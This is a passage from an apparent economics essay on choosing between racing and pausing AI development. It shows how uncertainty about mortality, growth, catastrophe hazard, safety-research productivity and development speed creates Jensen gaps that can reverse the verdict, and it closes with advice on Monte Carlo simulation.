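Uncertainty about mortality raises welfare by about 115 under the pause and 117 under the race, but the gain from racing depends on humanity surviving the adoption of AI. At a one-time risk of 4.5%, racing is better by 1.3 at the mean mortality rate but worse by 2.3 in expected welfare. A narrower range of mortality rates matters less, with a cutoff of 4.7% when mortality could be 0.5% or 1.5%.

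### A death rate that only AI changes

Now suppose that mortality without AI is known to be 1%, and that AI would lower it to an uncertain level. For an AI that brings infinite consumption and a certain mortality rate of 0.5%, Jones gives a cutoff of 30.4%. If mortality under AI is instead equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%, welfare after adoption is

½ × 7/0.011 + ½ × 7/0.019 = 502

compared with 467 at the mean. The pause is still worth 325, so the cutoff rises to 35.3%. Here the whole gap belongs to the race, and uncertainty favours racing. With 10% growth the cutoff rises from 29.0% to 34.2%.

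For γ above 1, uncertainty about the growth rate therefore makes AI less attractive, while uncertainty about the death rate under AI makes it more attractive. This is because extra consumption has diminishing returns, while extra years of life lose value only through discounting.

It also matters whether mortality is expressed as a death rate or a life expectancy. Death rates of 0.1% and 0.9% correspond to life expectancies of 1,000 and 111 years, which average 556. A modeller who enters that average gets a cutoff of 45%, well above the correct 35.3%, because discounting makes the last centuries of a very long life worth little. A certain life expectancy of about 254 years would give the correct cutoff.

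### Why lower discounting can favour either policy

Jones found that caring more about the future has opposite effects depending on whether AI extends life. He lowered ρ − b from 1% to −0.45% and recalculated the cutoffs for an AI that immediately brings infinite consumption.

| γ | No change in mortality, ρ − b = 1% | No change in mortality, ρ − b = −0.45% | AI halves mortality, ρ − b = 1% | AI halves mortality, ρ − b = −0.45% |
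|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

Without mortality gains, AI only brings forward prosperity that ordinary growth would eventually deliver. For γ = 2, getting it sooner is worth 1/(r + 0.02), which is never more than 50, while the future at risk is worth about 7/r. As r falls toward zero, the value of that future grows without limit, so the cutoff goes to zero.

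If AI reduces mortality, people can expect a longer future. Leaving consumption aside, if AI cuts mortality by an amount d, the future is worth ū/r under the pause and ū/(r − d) after a successful race, so the cutoff probability of catastrophe is d/r. For d = 0.5%, the cutoff is 25% at r = 2% and 91% at r = 0.55%, which is most of Jones's result.

A possible objection is that permanently lowering the death rate while the birth rate stays constant makes the population grow permanently faster. Jones responds by considering a world where a fixed number of people are born each year and live a fixed number of years. Doubling their lifespan doubles the steady-state population, and a planner who does not discount would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve this.

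The same reasoning explains the two mortality examples. Uncertainty about a common rate gives most weight to the scenario with the lowest r, and moves the cutoff toward the one that scenario would imply. Without mortality gains that cutoff is low. If AI also cuts mortality by half a point, it is high, and the effect of uncertainty reverses:

| What is uncertain (γ = 2, 10% growth) | Plug-in cutoff | Cutoff from expected welfare |
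|---|---|---|
| r without AI is 1% or 3%; AI does not change mortality | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| r without AI is 1% or 3%; AI cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% | 29.0% | 47.1% |
| Mortality under AI is 0.1% or 0.9% | 29.0% | 34.2% |
| Mortality without AI is 0.5% or 1.5%; AI halves it | 29.0% | 26.2% |

In the second row, the uncertainty comes from time preference or the birth rate. The effect is reversed in the last row because halving a death rate has the least effect where the rate is already low, and those worlds get the most weight in the average. A modeller therefore has to decide whether AI would reduce the death rate by a proportion or by a fixed number of percentage points.

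Low discounting can also make average welfare infinite. Jones chose a discount rate of −0.45% to keep welfare finite when mortality under AI is 0.5%. If mortality might instead be 0.1%, r would be negative in that case, and a planner maximizing average welfare would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

### Tarsney's model of the far future

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) compares two ways to spend $1 million when almost all the value at stake lies in the far future. One buys 10,000 years of healthy life through public health programmes. The other raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10^(−14), a deliberately pessimistic guess. The benefit of the second option lasts until a later event, such as another catastrophe or the rise of a replacement civilisation, makes the earlier rescue irrelevant. Tarsney assumes that such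 events arrive at a constant annual rate.

If humanity stays on Earth at a constant level of welfare, the value of the survival grant is proportional to 1/h until the planet becomes uninhabitable. If humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. The integral of t³e^(−ht) is 6/h⁴, so cutting the disruption rate tenfold can multiply the value by up to 10,000. The table gives the value of the survival grant as a multiple of the health grant.

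| Annual disruption rate | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 4.4 trillion |

The survival grant breaks even at a rate of 0.000135 a year with space settlement and 0.000000012 without it. The threshold with settlement depends heavily on how fast settlement proceeds. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, assumes that each new colony needs a thousand years to mature before its people move on, which lowers the threshold to 0.0000145.

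Tarsney considers it a mistake to rely on any single rate. Suppose space settlement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. If it happens, the disruption rate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being as low as one in a million, and is otherwise one in a thousand. The survival grant is then worth at least 47 health grants. The mean rate is still almost exactly one in a thousand, but if that rate were certain, the survival grant would be worth about 0.000012 health grants, given the same chance of settlement. Uncertainty about the rate therefore raises the grant's value by a factor of about four million.

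This invites the charge of fanaticism, that tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide everything. In the example, the survival grant ranks higher only because of a one-in-a-million combination of assumptions, and even then it has only a 2 × 10^(−14) chance of making any difference. Tarsney proposes measuring the problem by trimming the best and worst outcomes of each option until the ranking changes. He suggests that ignoring a probability of around 10^(−18) might be enough in some plausible cases, though with more optimistic inputs it might take 10^(−8) or more. He does not settle whether such dependence on tiny probabilities is a reason to reject the calculation, but thinks there are reasonable grounds for worry.

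The charge of Pascalian reasoning has less force against a planner deciding whether to race. Adopting AI might change the chance of extinction by a percentage point or more, so only the belief in a very long future can be Pascalian. Whether that belief is Pascalian depends on the distribution of the hazard. A 50% chance that the hazard is 0.1% is not remote, but the infinite value under the exponential belief comes entirely from hazards arbitrarily close to zero, which have very little probability.

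### Thorstad's argument from continuing risk

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that preventing extinction can be less valuable when extinction is more likely, although people who think it likely usually conclude the opposite. The reason is that a civilisation that survives one danger may soon fall to the next. In the simplest version of the argument, every century is worth v and carries the same extinction risk h, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − h)/h. This equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% a century, and of 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

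Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth f × v, whatever the level of risk. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut prevents more catastrophes, but each one prevented saves a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the cut is instead a fixed number of percentage points, its value is proportional to 1/h, so it is worth less if we expect later risk to be high.

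Uncertainty about the background risk h doesn't affect the value of a proportional cut in risk, but it greatly raises the value of a cut of fixed size. The choice between racing and pausing resembles the fixed case, since AI adds a given probability of losing everything. If background risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% a century, the expected value of the future is about 500 centuries, while its value at the mean risk is only 9. A one-time risk of 4% therefore reduces expected value by 20 centuries, compared with 0.4 when calculated at the mean risk.

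Thorstad accepts that reducing risk could have enormous value if humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk later. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries if risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards, but a tenth of a century if risk stays at 20% forever. *High risk, low reward* examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk (growing wisdom, rich societies spending more on safety, and settlement of other planets) and finds them inconclusive.

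Even inconclusive arguments that risk will fall in this way may be enough to make the cut valuable. If the probability that they are right is 10%, the cut is worth 16 centuries on average. Its value drops below one century only if that probability is below about 0.6%. Thorstad's case is stronger if the perils last a long time. If risk stays at 20% for 50 centuries, humanity has almost no chance of reaching the safe period, and the cut is again worth only a tenth of a century.

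*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, makes a related point about two economists' estimates of extinction risk. The Stern Review on climate change put the risk at 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are given equal weight, humanity's expected survival time is 5,500 years. This corresponds to a hazard of 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

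The effect can change whether biosecurity or global health saves life-years at a lower cost. Thorstad revisits an estimate that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would save life-years for as little as $31 each, in a version where biological extinction has a 0.008% chance per century. Including other extinction risks of 20% per century raises the cost to $12,500 per life-year, far above his benchmark of about $100 for global health. If the other risks are 1%, the cost is about $31 again. If 20% and 1% are equally likely, the cost per life-year at the mean risk of 10.5% is $3,400. Dividing the programme's cost by the expected number of life-years saved instead gives $62, which is below the benchmark.

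Thorstad objects in a footnote that the original estimate multiplies inputs that were averaged separately. He says this is correct only if their product never varies, but it is also correct if the inputs are independent. He is right, however, that they are not independent, because futures with more catastrophes contain fewer lives.

This matters mainly to planners who discount very little. *High risk, low reward* suggests that pessimism about extinction could replace time preference as a reason to discount the far future. But an extinction risk of 20% a century amounts to a discount rate of only 0.22% a year. Adding that to Jones's 2% discount rate raises the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth from 4.9% to 5.1%.

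Without time preference, and with births equal to deaths, r in Jones's model is just the background extinction hazard. Suppose γ = 2 and AI brings infinite consumption without affecting this hazard. If the hazard is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% a century, the highest risk worth taking is 0.76% when calculated at the mean hazard, but only 0.014% when calculated using expected welfare, because the future might be very long.

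The answer is very different if AI itself might make the future long. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, for example by putting one actor in a position to manage all the other risks. Suppose the background risk is 20% a century without AI, and a successful AI has a 10% chance of lowering it to 0.1%. The cutoff is then 11% when calculated at the mean hazard and 96% when calculated from expected welfare. Even a 1% chance would give an expected-welfare cutoff of 69%. These figures assume that pausing means giving up AI permanently. If a pause only delays AI, it preserves most of the chance of a long future, and the case for accepting such risks largely disappears.

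## Uncertain progress in safety research during a pause

A pause that only delays AI is worth most if safety research makes the later AI less dangerous. Nobody knows how fast that research would progress, and Jones's 2025 paper treats the effectiveness of safety spending as uncertain for the same reason. Because the chance of catastrophe falls nonlinearly as research advances, the expected welfare from a pause also differs from its welfare at the expected rate of progress, which is a Jensen gap.

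### Safety knowledge in Gan's model

Gan models the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost every cognitive task. A lab divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge S, which scales down the danger of every later model:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

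Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, is 75%. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, three quarters of which comes in the last three months.

The 75% figure is a judgment from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard alignment is, and offers the number only "for the sake of example". In the same example, the risk falls to about 40% if independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats 75% as the upper end of a range and also reports results for 25%.

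Gan attributes the fall from 75% to 40% to a 12-month pause at the start of the period. On that assumption, each month of safety research at its usual scale removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan sets this productivity to 1, so a productivity of 0.5 means that research produces half as much knowledge per month, but nobody has measured the true value.

### When uncertainty about safety progress raises the risk

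Suppose a modeller expects a pause to halve the cumulative hazard three times, from 1.386 to 0.173. The plug-in risk of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−0.173), or 16%. If the pause is instead equally likely to halve the hazard six times or not at all, the risk is either 2% or 75%, and the expected risk is 39%. The mean number of halvings is still three, but the expected risk is higher because three extra halvings lower the risk by only 14 percentage points, while three fewer raise it by 59.

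Uncertainty about research progress has two opposing effects on expected risk. Each halving removes half as much hazard as the one before, so uncertainty about the number of halvings raises the average remaining hazard from 0.173 to 0.704. A known hazard of 0.704 would mean a 51% risk, but survival probability is convex in the hazard, so the expected risk is lower, at 39%.

The stronger curvature depends on how much danger is left. Let H be the cumulative hazard that remains after the pause. The second derivative of the risk, 1 − e^(−H), with respect to safety knowledge is

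H × e^(−H) × (1 − H)

This is positive when H is below 1, meaning a risk below 63%. If H is below 1 in every possible case, uncertainty about safety progress raises the expected risk, so a pause looks better at mean productivity than it is in expectation.

If H is above 1 in every case, uncertainty lowers the expected risk. Suppose full speed carries a cumulative hazard of 4, which is a 98% risk, and the pause is expected to halve the hazard once. The plug-in risk is 86%. If zero and two halvings are equally likely, the expected risk is 81%, because two halvings would reduce the risk to 63%. When the possible values of H lie on both sides of 1, as in the example with zero or six halvings, whether uncertainty raises or lowers the expected risk depends on the whole distribution.

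Gan's full-speed hazard starts above 1, so the sign depends on the length of the pause. We calculated the figures below from Gan's formulas, assuming that productivity is equally likely to be zero or twice the fitted value and that full speed carries a 75% risk in both cases.

| Length of pause | Risk at mean productivity | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| 12 months | 40.0% | 46.4% |
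| 24 months | 18.1% | 39.9% |

Uncertainty hardly matters for a short pause, which cannot achieve much at any productivity. For a two-year pause it more than doubles the risk.

The gap between expected welfare and welfare at expected parameters can reverse a decision even when the risk is small. In Jones's second model with γ = 2, suppose society can either race, adopting AI now, or pause, adopting it after five years of 2% growth. If the one-time risk is 1.3% now, racing gives welfare of 337.2. Pausing gives 338.1 if it halves the risk three times, but 336.6 if it is equally likely to halve the risk zero or six times. The same reversal occurs for any current risk between about 1.0% and 1.6%.

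### The same uncertainty under racing

These calculations hold the risk of racing fixed at 75%. But a racing lab in Gan's model also uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, and the 75% already includes the benefit of that research. If safety research turns out to be useless, the risk of racing should be higher than 75%.

Gan varies productivity in two ways. One keeps the full-speed risk at 75% whatever the productivity. The other fixes the danger models would pose without any safety knowledge. We calculate that, under the second assumption, racing carries a 99.6% risk if productivity is zero and a 32% risk if it is twice the fitted value.

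| Productivity of safety research | Risk of race | Risk with 12-month pause | Advantage of pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value for certain | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| Zero or double, full-speed risk fixed at 75% | 75% | 46% | 29 points |
| Zero or double, underlying danger fixed | 66% | 53% | 13 points |
| Fitted value for certain, lower danger | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| Zero or double, lower underlying danger fixed | 38% | 35% | 3 points |

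In the third row, uncertainty makes racing look safer, because the race has a cumulative hazard above 1 at mean productivity. It also makes pausing look more dangerous, and the two effects together reduce the advantage of pausing by almost two thirds.

The last two rows use a lower level of danger, set so that racing at full speed carries a 25% risk at the fitted productivity of safety research. Uncertainty about that productivity raises the risk of both policies, by 13 percentage points for the race and 25 for the pause. The pause's risk rises more because its advantage depends on safety research working. If productivity is zero, both policies carry a risk of about 68%.

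The right row therefore depends on what the estimate of full-speed risk assumes. The second row applies to someone who is confident that this risk is 75%, whatever the reason, and the third to someone who arrived at 75% by assuming typical progress in safety research.

### Guarantees at the lowest plausible productivity

Gan models what a regulator can guarantee before learning productivity. A guarantee must hold at every productivity the regulator cannot rule out, so it depends on the lowest of these, not on an average over them.

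The regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard at or below 0.0492 for three leading companies together, or about 1.6% each. The AI Futures Project gives 1% a month as an example. The regulator also promises not to delay any level of capability by more than 12 months. This limit reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

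Without safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Research must halve the hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, so no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline if productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of its fitted value.

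Gan also constructs a policy that works at any productivity of at least 0.69. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Whether any policy works at productivities between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question.

At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. We calculate that full speed would carry a risk of about 88% at the same productivity. Gan instead compares the 8% with 75%, which is the risk at full speed and the fitted productivity. Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and receive nothing for the first 30 months. If the regulator can rule out a productivity below the fitted value, the smallest loss under a policy of this type is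 only 4.1%.

The same evidence can affect the average risk and the risk a regulator can guarantee very differently. Suppose safety research productivity has a 99% chance of being at the fitted value and a 1% chance of being zero. The average risk after a 12-month pause rises only from 40% to 40.6%, but a regulator who can't rule out zero productivity can't guarantee a risk below the final model's unprotected hazard. Evidence that productivity might be five times the fitted value would lower the average risk without changing what the regulator can guarantee.

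A guarantee is useful when nobody can defend a probability distribution for productivity. The regulator still has to decide which values to rule out, and the result depends heavily on that choice, much as Weitzman's result depends on the floor for consumption. The guarantee also covers less than it might seem to, because a hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan's policy carries far less risk than that because its hazard is below the ceiling for most of that time.

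A ceiling without a deadline makes the length of the delay uncertain instead of the risk. The minimum time needed to make the final model safe enough is 17.2 months divided by productivity. Because this is convex in productivity, uncertainty raises the expected minimum. If productivity is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the expected minimum is 22.9 months, compared with 17.2 months at the average productivity of 1. In Gan's simulations, a ceiling that delays development by 12 months at the fitted productivity delays it by 25 months at half that productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. Rules that fix how labs use their computing power instead fix the dates and leave the risk uncertain.

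### Hazard and the speed of development

The danger also depends on how fast development goes after a pause. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research produces nothing. Computing power keeps growing while the lab waits, so the lab later spends less time at the most dangerous levels of capability. Waiting adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster progress afterwards reduces it by 0.20.

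This result depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. The AI Futures Project worries that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. If hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, that catch-up could add more risk than the pause removed.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study how the speed of technological development affects the chance of long-run survival. The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* derives the role of curvature. Suppose development at speed v creates a hazard proportional to v^ζ per year. A given advance takes a time proportional to 1/v, so its cumulative hazard is proportional to

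v^ζ × 1/v = v^(ζ−1)

Faster development makes the advance more dangerous if ζ is above 1, makes it less dangerous if ζ is below 1, and has no effect if ζ equals 1. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper in which they likewise conclude that faster growth increases this kind of risk if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation.

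Suppose an advance takes 24 months at a steady pace, with a cumulative hazard of 0.2, which implies an 18% risk. If ζ is 2, a lab that stands still for the first year and then moves twice as fast faces four times the hazard for half as long. The cumulative hazard doubles to 0.4, and the risk rises to 33%. If the hazard is proportional to speed, the risk stays at 18%.

Uncertainty about speed can similarly raise the expected risk over a fixed period. If the pace over those 24 months is equally likely to be zero or double, the expected risk is 28% when ζ is 2, compared with 18% at the mean pace. With a proportional hazard, the expected risk is 16%, slightly less than at the mean pace, because the only remaining effect comes from the survival probability being convex in speed. In general, uncertainty about speed raises the expected risk where the cumulative hazard is below 1 − 1/ζ, which is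 0.5 for ζ = 2.

But the slow and fast futures in this example end with different capabilities. If development reaches the same point in either case, the result depends on whether the modeller averages speeds or durations. Suppose ζ is 2 and the pace is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the original, so the advance takes 48 or 16 months. The expected risk is 17.7%. The risk calculated at the mean speed is 18.1%, but at the mean duration of 32 months it is only 13.9%. A modeller who starts from the average forecast duration of the transition would underestimate the risk.

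If the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress, the total risk incurred in reaching a given capability is the same at any speed, so uncertainty about speed does not affect it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Jones's AI model makes this assumption. In that model, a planner who decides to stop at a particular level of consumption faces the same chance of extinction on the way there whether growth is fast or slow.

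Policy can offset some of the danger of faster development. In the 2024 model, a planner gives up consumption to reduce the hazard, and faster development justifies a larger sacrifice. Once such efforts are under way, a brief acceleration raises cumulative risk only if ζ exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the hazard responds to the planner's restraint. For γ = 2 and β = 1.5, that threshold is 2.5 instead of 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the model overemphasises one reason for the higher threshold, because it assumes that the same safety effort protects against all concurrent experiments. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs.

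Slow development also increases the risk from existing dangers, because the state hazard that builds up over a given advance is inversely proportional to the speed v. If ζ is above 1, an intermediate speed minimises the total risk. The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* finds that this speed is typically positive and may easily be high.

When there is also state hazard, uncertainty about speed raises expected risk even if step hazard is proportional to speed. Suppose state hazard and step hazard each contribute 0.1 at the original pace, for a total risk of 18%. If the pace is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the original, the expected risk is 21%, whether ζ is 1 or 2, because the slow case adds more months of state hazard than the fast case removes.

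## Adding the effects: when the verdict between racing and pausing changes

A planner choosing between racing and pausing is usually unsure about several inputs at once, and the Jensen gaps from those inputs can add up or cancel. The table shows which way the comparison moves when a modeller replaces a single value of one input with its full distribution and holds the others fixed, assuming γ is above 1. The last column also assumes that beliefs about each input have a long upper tail, so the median is below the mean. For growth without AI, it assumes symmetric beliefs instead.

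| Uncertain input | Where it enters welfare | Curvature of welfare | Values that matter most | Correction to the mean plug-in | Correction to the median plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time risk δ | 1 − δ, race only | None | High risks, which set the mean | None | Toward pausing |
| Yearly hazard δ, unknown but fixed | e^(−δT), race only | Convex | Low hazards | Toward racing | Toward pausing over decades, racing over centuries |
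| Growth with AI | −1/(r + (γ−1)g), race only | Concave | Slow growth | Toward pausing | Either way |
| Growth without AI | −1/(r + (γ−1)g), pause only | Concave | Slow growth | Toward racing | Toward racing |
| Death rate that AI does not change | 1/r, both policies | Convex | Low death rates | Toward pausing | Toward pausing, by less |
| Death rate under AI | 1/r, race only | Convex | Low death rates | Toward racing | Either way |
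| Productivity of safety research in a pause | e^(−H), pause only; research lowers H | Concave if H is below 1 | Low productivity | Toward racing if H is below 1 | Either way |

With log utility, uncertainty about growth has no effect, and for γ below 1 the growth rows reverse.

Welfare at the median growth rate with AI can be lower or higher than expected welfare. In the earlier case where AI has a 10% chance of raising growth to 82% and otherwise leaves it at 2%, the risk cutoff is zero when calculated at the median growth rate but 0.7% when calculated from expected welfare. But if the logarithm of growth follows a bell curve of modest width, expected welfare is below welfare at the median whenever median growth exceeds r/(γ−1), which is 2% for γ = 2.

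Which policy is better depends on the size of each gap as well as its direction. The next two examples reverse the verdict, one from racing to pausing and the other from pausing to racing.

### Race at the mean inputs, pause in expected welfare

This example uses Jones's model with a one-time risk and γ = 2. Growth with AI is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, and the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, independently of growth. Without AI, growth is 2% and welfare is 325.

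With the mean inputs of 10% growth and a 3.7% risk, racing gives a welfare of 0.963 × 341.7 = 329.0, which is 4.0 higher than pausing. If the risk is instead the median of 1%, with the same growth, racing gives 338.3 and the difference rises to 13.3.

The full calculation has six equally likely cases. The table gives the welfare of racing in each, after allowing for the risk.

| Growth with AI | Risk 0.1% | Risk 1% | Risk 10% |
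|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 324.7 | 321.8 | 292.5 |
| 18% | 344.7 | 341.6 | 310.5 |

The average is 322.6, so pausing is better by 2.4. Racing is better only if growth turns out fast and the risk is 1% or less. With 2% growth, racing is worse at every level of risk, because AI then adds nothing.

Using the mean risk instead of the median lowers the welfare of racing by 9.2, and averaging over growth lowers it by another 6.4. Neither correction alone would change the verdict. Racing would still be better than pausing by 4.0 with the mean risk and growth kept at 10%, and by 6.7 with the median risk and welfare averaged over growth.

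The choice of calculation changes the verdict only for a fairly narrow range of beliefs. Racing is better on both calculations if the highest of the three risks is below 7.9%, and pausing is better on both if it is above 13.5%. With the original risks, the verdict changes only if the possible growth rates are at least 6.9 percentage points above and below 10%.

### Pause at the mean inputs, race in expected welfare

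In Jones's model with a yearly hazard, suppose society can either run advanced AI for 40 years or never start. Utility is logarithmic and AI brings 10% growth, so a year of life is worth 6 under the pause and 10 to survivors of the race. The hazard is constant and equally likely to be 0.1% or 2.9% a year.

If welfare is calculated at the mean hazard of 1.5%, humanity has a 54.9% chance of surviving and racing is worth 5.5, so society should pause. If survival is instead averaged across the low hazard, where it is 96.1%, and the high hazard, where it is 31.3%, the chance of surviving is 63.7%. The expected welfare of racing is then 6.4, so society should race.

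This result depends on the planner's probability that AI is almost safe. Racing is better only if the probability of the 0.1% hazard is above 44%, so a planner who puts it at 40% should pause.

The choice is also all or nothing. If society could choose how long to run the AI, racing for about seven years would be slightly better than pausing, even at a known hazard of 1.5%.

### What decides whether a gap matters

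A gap changes the verdict only if it is larger than the lead it opposes. The table changes one assumption at a time. Leads in the one-time-risk example are totals over the whole future, while those in the yearly-hazard example are per year, so their sizes aren't comparable.

| Example | Assumption changed | Race's lead at the mean inputs | Race's lead in expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time risk | None | +4.0 | −2.4 |
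| One-time risk | Highest risk is 5% | +9.7 | +3.2 |
| One-time risk | Growth is 6% or 14% | +4.0 | +3.0 |
| One-time risk | γ = 1.5 | +24.4 | +11.0 |
| One-time risk | γ = 3 | −5.9 | −8.3 |
| Yearly hazard | None | −0.51 | +0.37 |
| Yearly hazard | Race lasts 10 years | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Yearly hazard | Hazard is 1% or 2% | −0.51 | −0.40 |
| Yearly hazard | Hazard changes every year | −0.51 | −0.49 |
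| Yearly hazard | γ = 2 | −2.17 | −1.55 |

The mean risk's distance from the threshold is the easiest thing to check. In the one-time-risk example, any mean risk below 3.0% favours racing and any above 4.9% favours pausing, whether or not the modeller averages over growth. So a planner whose mean risk is 0.5% or 20% can skip the averaging.

That distance also depends on how rich people are. Jones points out that people with low consumption would be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption at the American average but only 2.5 at half that level. For a society at half the American average with the same beliefs about risk and growth, racing is better by 21.0 at the mean inputs and by 8.2 in expected welfare. At twice the American average, pausing is better on both calculations. The two calculations therefore give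 opposite verdicts at average American consumption but agree at half and double that level.

Uncertainty about a yearly hazard matters more when exposure lasts longer. If the yearly hazard is either 0.1% or 2.9%, the gap between expected welfare and welfare at the expected hazard is 0.015 in a five-year race and 0.88 in a 40-year race, about 60 times as large.

The verdict depends heavily on γ in both examples. In the one-time-risk example, it reverses only for γ between about 1.85 and 2.24, a narrower range than economists usually consider. In the yearly-hazard example, setting γ to 2 caps the value of a year of life at 7, even with infinite consumption, so racing is better only if the chance of survival is above 86%. The expected chance is 64%, so pausing is better.

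The gap grows more than proportionally with the spread. Hazards of 0.1% and 2.9% are 2.8 times as far from their mean as hazards of 1% and 2%, and the gap is eight times as large.

### Combining gaps when growth and risk are related

Let S be the chance that humanity survives the race and U the welfare it then has, with both depending on the uncertain inputs. The expected welfare of racing is

E[SU] = E[S] × E[U] + Cov(S, U)

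The covariance is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. It is zero if the inputs that determine S are independent of those that determine U. Writing S̄ and Ū for the values at the mean inputs, the total gap is

(E[S] − S̄) × Ū + E[S] × (E[U] − Ū) + Cov(S, U)

In the one-time-risk example, only the middle term matters, and it equals 0.963 × (335 − 341.7), or −6.4. In the yearly-hazard example, the whole gap comes from survival and equals 0.088 × 10, or 0.88.

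The two gaps can also have opposite signs. Suppose γ = 1.5, a 40-year race has a hazard of 0.1% or 1.1%, and growth is 2% or 18%. At the mean inputs, racing is worth 6.08 and pausing is worth 6. Uncertainty about the hazard adds 0.12 to the value of racing, but uncertainty about growth subtracts 0.34, so the expected welfare from racing is 5.86 and pausing is better. A modeller who allowed only for uncertainty about the hazard would overestimate the value of racing and wrongly prefer it, by a wider margin than at the mean inputs.

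If fast growth tends to come with high risk, the covariance between S and U is negative and lowers the expected welfare of racing by an amount that neither gap includes. In the yearly-hazard example, suppose growth is 2% when the hazard is 0.1% and 18% when it is 2.9%. The covariance is then −1.04, and the expected welfare of racing falls from 6.4 to 5.3, so the planner should pause instead of race. A correlation of −0.36 would be enough to eliminate racing's advantage over pausing.

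Dependence between survival and welfare matters much less in the one-time-risk example. Their covariance can't exceed the product of their standard deviations, which are 0.045 for survival and 10 for welfare. It could therefore add or subtract at most 0.45, too little to overcome the pause's lead of 2.4.

### Running the comparison as a simulation

These examples have few enough cases to average by hand. With many inputs and continuous distributions, a modeller can estimate the same averages with a Monte Carlo simulation:

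1. Choose a joint distribution for all the inputs, including any dependence between them.
2. Draw one set of inputs and use it to compute the welfare of both policies.
3. Record the welfare of racing minus the welfare of pausing.
4. Repeat many times, then average the differences.
5. Divide the standard deviation of the differences by the square root of the number of draws. This is the standard error of the average.
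6. Compute plug-in welfare at the means of the same distributions, so that the comparison measures a true Jensen gap.

Using the same draws for both policies removes noise unrelated to the choice between them. In the earlier example, both policies face the same discount rate, either 1% or 3%, and the one-time risk is 4.5%. Pausing is better by 2.3 on average, but each policy's welfare is over 440 higher at the low rate than at the high one. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.5 takes 81 draws if the policies share them, but about 400,000 per policy if each has its own.

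It also helps to multiply welfare by the survival probability in each draw. In the one-time-risk example, simulating whether extinction happens in each draw instead would require about 13 times as many draws for the same precision.

The modeller should average welfare before calculating a cutoff, because an average of cutoffs can be very different from the correct one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what risk of everyone dying would be worth taking to increase the life expectancy of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch would give them 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk, or cutoff, is 97%. If it would give them 60 years, the cutoff is 33%.

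If those outcomes are equally likely, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 730 years, which gives a cutoff of 1 − 40/730, or 94.5%. At a risk of 80%, launching would still provide an expected 146 years. Averaging the cutoffs for the two outcomes gives only 65%, which is too low because it weights the outcomes equally, although far more life is at stake in one of them. In this model, the average cutoff also equals the cutoff at the mean death rate, so averaging cutoffs reproduces the plug-in error.

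Counting how many draws favor racing can also mislead. If growth with AI is known to be 10% and the one-time risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 20%, racing wins in two of the three cases. But the mean risk is 7.0%, above the 4.9% cutoff for γ = 2, so the planner should pause.

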